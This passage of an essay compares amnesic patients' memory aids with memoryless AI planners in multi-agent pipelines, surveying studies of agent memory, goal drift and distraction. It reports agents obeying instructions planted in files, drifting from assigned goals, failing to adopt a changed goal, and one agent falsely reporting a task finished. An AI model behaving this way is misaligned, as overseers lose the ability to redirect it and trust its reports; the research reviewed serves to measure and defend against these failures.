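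Carers can't always wait for a patient to agree to a memory aid. The young woman in Kime's study resisted her chime at first but later relied on it. If her therapists had accepted her first refusal, she might have remained much more dependent on other people. But therapists can't assume that every patient who objects will be grateful later. J.A. refused paper reminders but was willing to get texts instead, so nobody had to overrule him.

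### Endorsing an instruction or obeying it

The students who accepted the extra word were only agreeing that it had been on the list. Someone who reads "phone your sister" must also decide whether to phone her, and he may be sure that the entry is genuine and still not want to. A person endorses a written intention if he considers it and finds it worth carrying out for reasons of his own, but merely obeys it if he would have done whatever was on the page.

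An observer watching someone take a tablet can't tell whether he knows what it is for or is merely obeying a written instruction. Asking him afterwards is not much better, because he may think of a reason only when asked. It is more informative to ask before he acts, and to see what happens when an entry is wrong. If a message told him to take ten of his blood pressure tablets, he would probably question it if he knew what they were for, but would start taking them if he were merely obeying.

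An amnesic person who reasons as well as H.M. or K.C. can still decide whether he endorses an instruction each time he reads it, as long as the entry includes the reason for it. Endorsement and compliance can also coincide. R.P.'s husband thought that she acted on her pager's messages because they seemed to come from someone else. If he was right, she was complying with what felt like a request for something she had already decided she wanted.

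A patient's change of mind is difficult to interpret. A man agrees on Monday to go to a rehabilitation session on Thursday, but when he reads the entry that day, he says he does not want to go. He may have a good new reason, or he may have forgotten the reason that persuaded him on Monday. His carer can't tell which until someone explains that reason again and he has had a chance to reconsider.

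## AI planners that keep no memory between planning cycles

At the start of every cycle, a memoryless planner is like the man reading Thursday's entry about his rehabilitation session. It does not remember the reasons for the plan and has to rely on the information currently available to it.

### An open agency pipeline

Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, contrasts two ways of picturing advanced AI. One is a single agent that has goals, makes plans and acts on them, and its plans may be hidden from people. The other, which he calls an open agency, divides the work. People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models propose different plans. Separate critics, human or artificial, compare the plans and help choose one. Task agents then carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, and monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

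Drexler is describing roles, and one very capable model could fill several of them. He doesn't discuss how much a planner should remember, but since the goal comes with each request, the planner can start afresh every time. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a summary of his recent writing, he accepts that agentic systems are possible but objects when people assume a unitary agent.

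### One task over three cycles

Suppose a town library wants to move its catalog of 6,000 books to a new program by the end of June.

1. The planner receives the instructions, which are to move the catalog by 30 June without losing any loan records. There are no notes yet. It proposes three plans. A second model and a librarian reject two of them, one because it would shut down the old catalog first. They approve the third, which starts with a trial of 500 books. A task agent copies the 500 and notes that 20 titles with accents came out garbled. The system then resets the planner.
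2. The planner receives the same instructions, the approved plan and the note about accents. It proposes repairing the 20 titles and copying the other 5,500 books. The critics approve, and the task agent does both. The librarian adds a note that a school will use the old catalog until September. The system resets the planner again.
3. All 6,000 books are now in the new catalog. Deleting the old catalog would be a natural last step, and without the librarian's note the planner might well propose it. With the note, it proposes keeping the old catalog until September and checking the loan records.

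The planner remembered nothing from one cycle to the next, but the work still moved forward. Five things lasted through the resets:

- The model weights, the numbers set by training, hold the planner's general knowledge and its usual ways of responding.
- The instructions contain the goal and the deadline.
- The notes contain what people and agents learned along the way.
- The approved plan shows which approach the critics chose.
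- The altered world, here the new catalog, shows how much of the work is finished.

If the task agent had crashed before writing a note in the second cycle, the planner could still have seen that the copying was complete. An amnesic person does much the same when he infers from an empty cup that he has drunk his coffee. But the planner could not have learned about the school from either catalog.

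### How the pipeline compares with the patients

| Part | People with brain injuries | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting dispositions | Preferences, old knowledge, and habits that practice can change | Trained tendencies in the weights, which stay fixed between cycles |
| Store | Notebook, calendar, or a relative's memory | Instructions, notes and approved plans |
| Delivery | Pager, hourly chime, or a relative's reminder | Software that puts the record into the planner's input |
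| Starting the action | Sometimes fails even when the person knows the plan, as with R.P. | A scheduler that starts the planner and task agents |
| Resisting irrelevant cues | Fails in utilization behavior | The models' ability to tell relevant text from irrelevant text, with critics as a second check |
| Checking the record | Handwriting, surroundings, and help from carers | Comparison with the files, dates on entries, limits on who can edit them |

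Unlike the patients, the planner doesn't have to remember that it has notes, because the pipeline delivers them. But patients can learn to use their notes better, as the young woman with the hourly chime did with her datebook over 64 days. A planner with fixed weights gets no better at using its notes over repeated cycles unless developers retrain it or someone improves its instructions.

### The argument from patients to planners

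The case for a lasting purpose in such a pipeline has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people with severe amnesia pursue long-term goals with their plans stored outside their heads.
2. The whole arrangement of person, records, reminders and helpers keeps them on course.
3. A pipeline can have parts that do the same jobs.
4. So resetting the planner does not by itself prevent the system from having a lasting purpose.

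"Lasting purpose" here means that the system keeps working toward the same result over many cycles and adjusts when something gets in the way. It doesn't require that any part of the system wants the result.

J.C. and the young woman with the chime support the first premise. They were unusually successful, but one good case is enough to show that something is possible. The evidence is weaker for long projects, because most of it concerns appointments, medication and chores, which either recur or are over within days. J.C.'s work on his own memory system is the best example of a long project, and he had help with it.

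The second premise is plausible, but the patients contribute a lot to the arrangement. K.C. had settled preferences about money, and others have learned habits that were not written in any notebook. Helpers can also contribute so much that it is hard to say whose purpose the patient is pursuing. V.J.A.'s rehabilitation plan, for example, was arguably as much his wife's as his own. The library's plan likewise belongs to the librarian, and the planner would work just as steadily for someone else.

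A reset planner also keeps a good deal, because its weights persist between cycles. Losing everything from the previous cycle is therefore less drastic than it sounds. But the tendencies it learned in training are not obviously a substitute for K.C.'s preferences, which were about his own life.

Whether the third premise holds depends partly on engineering. Software can put the whole record in front of the planner in every cycle, whereas a notebook could not do this for John Mills, who forgot that he had one. But a system with all the right parts can still fail, as R.P. did, because some of them work badly. Tests of AI agents show which parts are weak.

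This conclusion leaves open whether resets make a lasting purpose less likely, and it assumes that the record survives. If the library's staff deleted the instructions and notes along with the planner's memory, the next planner would find 500 books in a half-empty catalog and have to guess what they were for.

### Keeping an agent going with notes

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an AI coding assistant that works by itself for tens of hours, although the system resets it every hour. Five minutes before each reset, an automatic message prompts it to update its memory files, which stay in its workspace for the next session. The researchers added the resets because the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Automatically summarizing the conversation when it grew too long had not been enough to keep the agent working, but resetting it helped.

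The agent also often announced that it was done and stopped, so the researchers sent an automatic reply, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Like the "STOP" texts, the reply contains no goal. The need for it shows that software does not always start an action automatically. The example is better evidence of continued activity than of a lasting purpose, because some sessions began with no goal beyond the word "Begin".

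Keeping the whole history does not guarantee consistent performance either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went badly off course in some runs and rarely recovered. There was no clear connection between these failures and how full the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was.

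Notes are much less useful if the agent has to decide when to read them. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a small study of coding agents, found that the agents almost never consulted a memory store on their own, even when it held useful facts. When software inserted the same facts as soon as a cue showed they were needed, the agents received them every time. Patients with a diary and patients with a pager differ in a similar way. But Mills had forgotten his notebook, whereas these agents had a memory tool available and did not use it.

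Summaries are a poor place to keep unusual instructions. In the same study, the summary of the agents' work lost all ten planted facts the first time the software shortened it, while the separate store still supplied all ten after 138 rounds. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a more gradual loss. It tracked 20 project requirements through repeated summarizing, and 91% survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. All 20 survived in the full conversation and in a separate store.

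The researchers had deliberately chosen unusual requirements, such as an older version of a programming language. When a requirement disappeared, the agent went back to the ordinary choice with no sign that anything was missing. An amnesic person whose new appointment is missing from the diary would follow his old routine in the same way. In the library example, a summary might drop the note about the school, and the ordinary choice would be to delete the old catalog.

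### Facts that agents recall but do not use

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether AI systems act on what they can recall. They gave 16 systems conversations that revealed 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. For each preference, they asked the system about it directly, for example whether the user had any seasonal allergies, and separately made a request to which the same fact was relevant, such as planning a spring picnic. Another model judged whether its response to the request took the preference into account better than a response produced without any memory.

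When users had stated a preference outright, GPT-4o recalled it 99% of the time but acted on only 38% of the preferences it recalled. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled, on average across those that users stated outright, mentioned in passing or only implied. Systems were worst at acting on preferences about health and therapy.

This sounds like R.P. However, Feng and colleagues then examined 722 failures by Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and passes them to a small model, GPT-4o mini. In each case, the system recalled the preference when asked but did not act on it.

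| What the model received | Share of failures it put right |
|---|---|
| The original conversation | 31% |
| A plain statement, such as that the user has a pollen allergy | A further 53% |
| Neither helped | 16% remained |

Most of these failures therefore came from not finding the right conversation or not recognizing its importance. In amnesia, an unopened notebook or an entry too vague to follow would cause similar problems. Only the last 16% look like goal neglect, and even in those cases the model may not have connected a pollen allergy with a picnic. R.P., by contrast, understood why she needed her medication but had difficulty getting started.

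*Keep It InMind* (2026) found a more extreme failure to deliver stored facts to the model. Most of the memory systems it tested answered direct questions about a stored fact almost perfectly, even after 38 other sessions. But when a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model in at most 12% of runs. One system could recall a user's nut allergy when asked about it, but when asked for a dessert, it recommended macarons, which contain almonds. It searched its memory for text similar to the request, and a dessert request has little similarity to a note about an allergy.

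Delivering the whole record every cycle would solve that problem, but agents sometimes fail to use information they have received. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), one memory system supplied text containing the correct value in 55 of the hardest cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. In tasks that involved several facts, even agents that received a complete transcript ignored up to half of them. Similarly, people in the letter task were more likely to neglect a rule when they had more rules to follow, though nobody has shown that the causes are related.

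### Goal drift

An agent can also start with the right goal and gradually stop following it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received emails and news articles that favored the other goal, though none contained an instruction to switch goals.

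The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that a model invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When a short instruction told the models to maximize profits, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Scores were significantly lower when the instruction also said that profit was their only goal and that they should completely ignore emissions.

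In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a time and then switch to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 such runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying suitable new ones.

A model that keeps buying for profit after the goal has changed resembles a frontal patient who keeps sorting cards by the old rule. To find out why this drift happens, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a long stretch of meaningless repetition. This caused much less drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. Drift rose when they filled that phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies. The models seem to continue patterns in their own past behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation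 were not significant.

Luria's patients could still state their instructions, but the models with the most drift often could not. When asked for its goal at the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually stated one that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, which all kept to their goal for 30 rounds under the same kind of pressure. Each newer model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 rounds and let drift from its goal. A reset planner is in a similar position when it inherits a full record of earlier work.

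Several models, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which work through a problem before answering, usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the right goal. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held.

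These models resemble R.P. more than the earlier ones did, since they could identify the goal but still failed to meet it. But unclear instructions may explain some of the failures. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only when told explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already owned, whereas R.P. knew what getting ready for bed involved. Most models also recovered well in a second simulation, where they ranked emergency room patients, so the problem depends heavily on the task.

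A reset could therefore help or do harm, depending on what the next planner receives. A planner given the goal, the approved plan and the results might escape a bad pattern, while one given the full transcript might continue it. Menon and colleagues did not compare these two kinds of record.

### Irrelevant content on the screen

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on 1,198 simulated screens in *Caution for the Environment*. For each screen, the model was given a goal and had to choose the next action. Each screen also contained a distraction irrelevant to the goal, such as a pop-up coupon or a fake search result. GPT-4o followed the distraction 9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GLM-4v 28%.

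When Ma and colleagues tried to make the screen easier to understand by giving GPT-4o a written list of possible actions, the share of pop-ups it followed rose from 7% to 26%. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) notes that the original tests relied on screenshots, and cites evidence that agents are more robust when they also receive a text description of the page's structure. All ten models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

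Clicking on a pop-up resembles utilization behavior, because something in view triggers an action that does not serve the goal. But unlike a comb on a table, a pop-up contains a request to click on it, so the models may be closer to a patient who misreads the examiner and thinks he is supposed to use the object.

Newer tests use longer tasks. *AndroidReality* (2026) illustrates its tests with an agent that had to turn a phone's brightness up to the maximum. A message notification appeared, and the agent correctly dismissed it. The agent was then back on the home screen and reported that it had finished, although it had not changed the brightness. An amnesic person interrupted by the doorbell can also abandon an errand, but he does so because he has forgotten it. The agent may only have failed to compare the screen with its instructions. When a separate component made that comparison, the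 agent went back and completed the task. This single example shows how a critic could help a pipeline.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test, in *No More, No Less*. They removed a necessary detail from the instructions for each of 89 computing tasks and put it in a file or other material that the agent was likely to read. They placed a harmless but irrelevant instruction beside it, such as one to create an extra file. The agent had to use the detail and ignore the irrelevant instruction. The table shows four of the ten models they tested.

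| Model | Completed the task after seeing the detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

The first column covers only tasks that the model could do with complete instructions. The overall score is the product of the other two, so a model has to do well on both.

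Many agents completed the task but also did the irrelevant job. They still had the goal, a little like the man in the 1989 experiment, who used nearby objects mainly between tasks. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks but ignored few of the irrelevant instructions, so general ability does not guarantee that a model will choose the right instructions to follow. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also shows that over-compliance is avoidable in language models.

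Mavali and colleagues tried six defenses against irrelevant instructions. The defenses that stopped agents from following these instructions often also stopped them from using necessary details. This is likely because a reminder and a distraction can influence action through the same route, as in the example of the pager and the comb. A planner that finds its purpose in files therefore can't be made safe simply by ignoring every instruction in them.

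### Outdated entries

A pipeline's notes can become outdated, just as a pager message about a discontinued tablet can. *Knowing the Store* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. If the agent finds the plan but not the cancellation, it will help the user prepare for the cancelled hike. The paper cites a test whose questions required agents to combine several facts, some of which had changed. No memory system answered more than 7% correctly, and the best model with the full history in its input answered 28% correctly.

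*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports cases in which an old memory influenced an agent's answer even though the agent recognized a newer one. It recommends marking each memory as active, replaced, contradicted or only of historical interest.

A memory system that uses a language model to extract facts can also be easier to mislead than one with fixed rules. *When Does Memory Help?* tested both kinds with outdated records added, and the language-model version accepted some that the fixed-rule version rejected. The resulting harm was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it was for another system that combined several methods.

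Unlike Clive Wearing, who rejected his own entries, the agents in these tests accepted records they should have rejected.

### Whether the planner has to want the goal

K.C. could compare an instruction with his own preferences before deciding whether to follow it, but a planner may have no preferences of its own. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* argues that some systems could supply useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of their own in any meaningful sense.

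Others doubt that a system can so easily plan without wanting anything. In a discussion titled *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one person says he can think of plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. Another replies that this shows only that someone can plan a thing without wanting that thing, not that someone can plan without wanting anything at all. One contributor accepts that language models do not seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless someone tries to give them some through a prompt or the surrounding software. An open agency pipeline does something similar by supplying the same goal every cycle.

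The argument from patients to planners concerns what the whole system does, so it doesn't depend on who is right. But the dispute matters for the comparison with endorsement. If someone added a note telling the library's planner to delete the loan records, the planner might reject it because the note conflicts with the planner's instructions or with tendencies acquired in training. That would protect the records without showing that the planner cared about them.

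Drexler expects a planner's goal to be easy to change, because a planner that receives its goal as a prompt can respond to a new prompt. A reader's reply, *the open agency model*, objects that corporations and ant colonies also have many parts, yet their goals can be very hard to change, and concludes that people have to examine each design.

Menon and colleagues tested something close to this in their investment simulation. After 15 rounds with the goal of maximizing profit, they changed the goal in the instructions to minimizing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to adopt the new goal, with 15 rounds of profit-seeking still in their record. If the library reversed its decision on the new program, it would therefore be safer to withdraw the approved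 plan and update the notes as well as rewrite the instructions.
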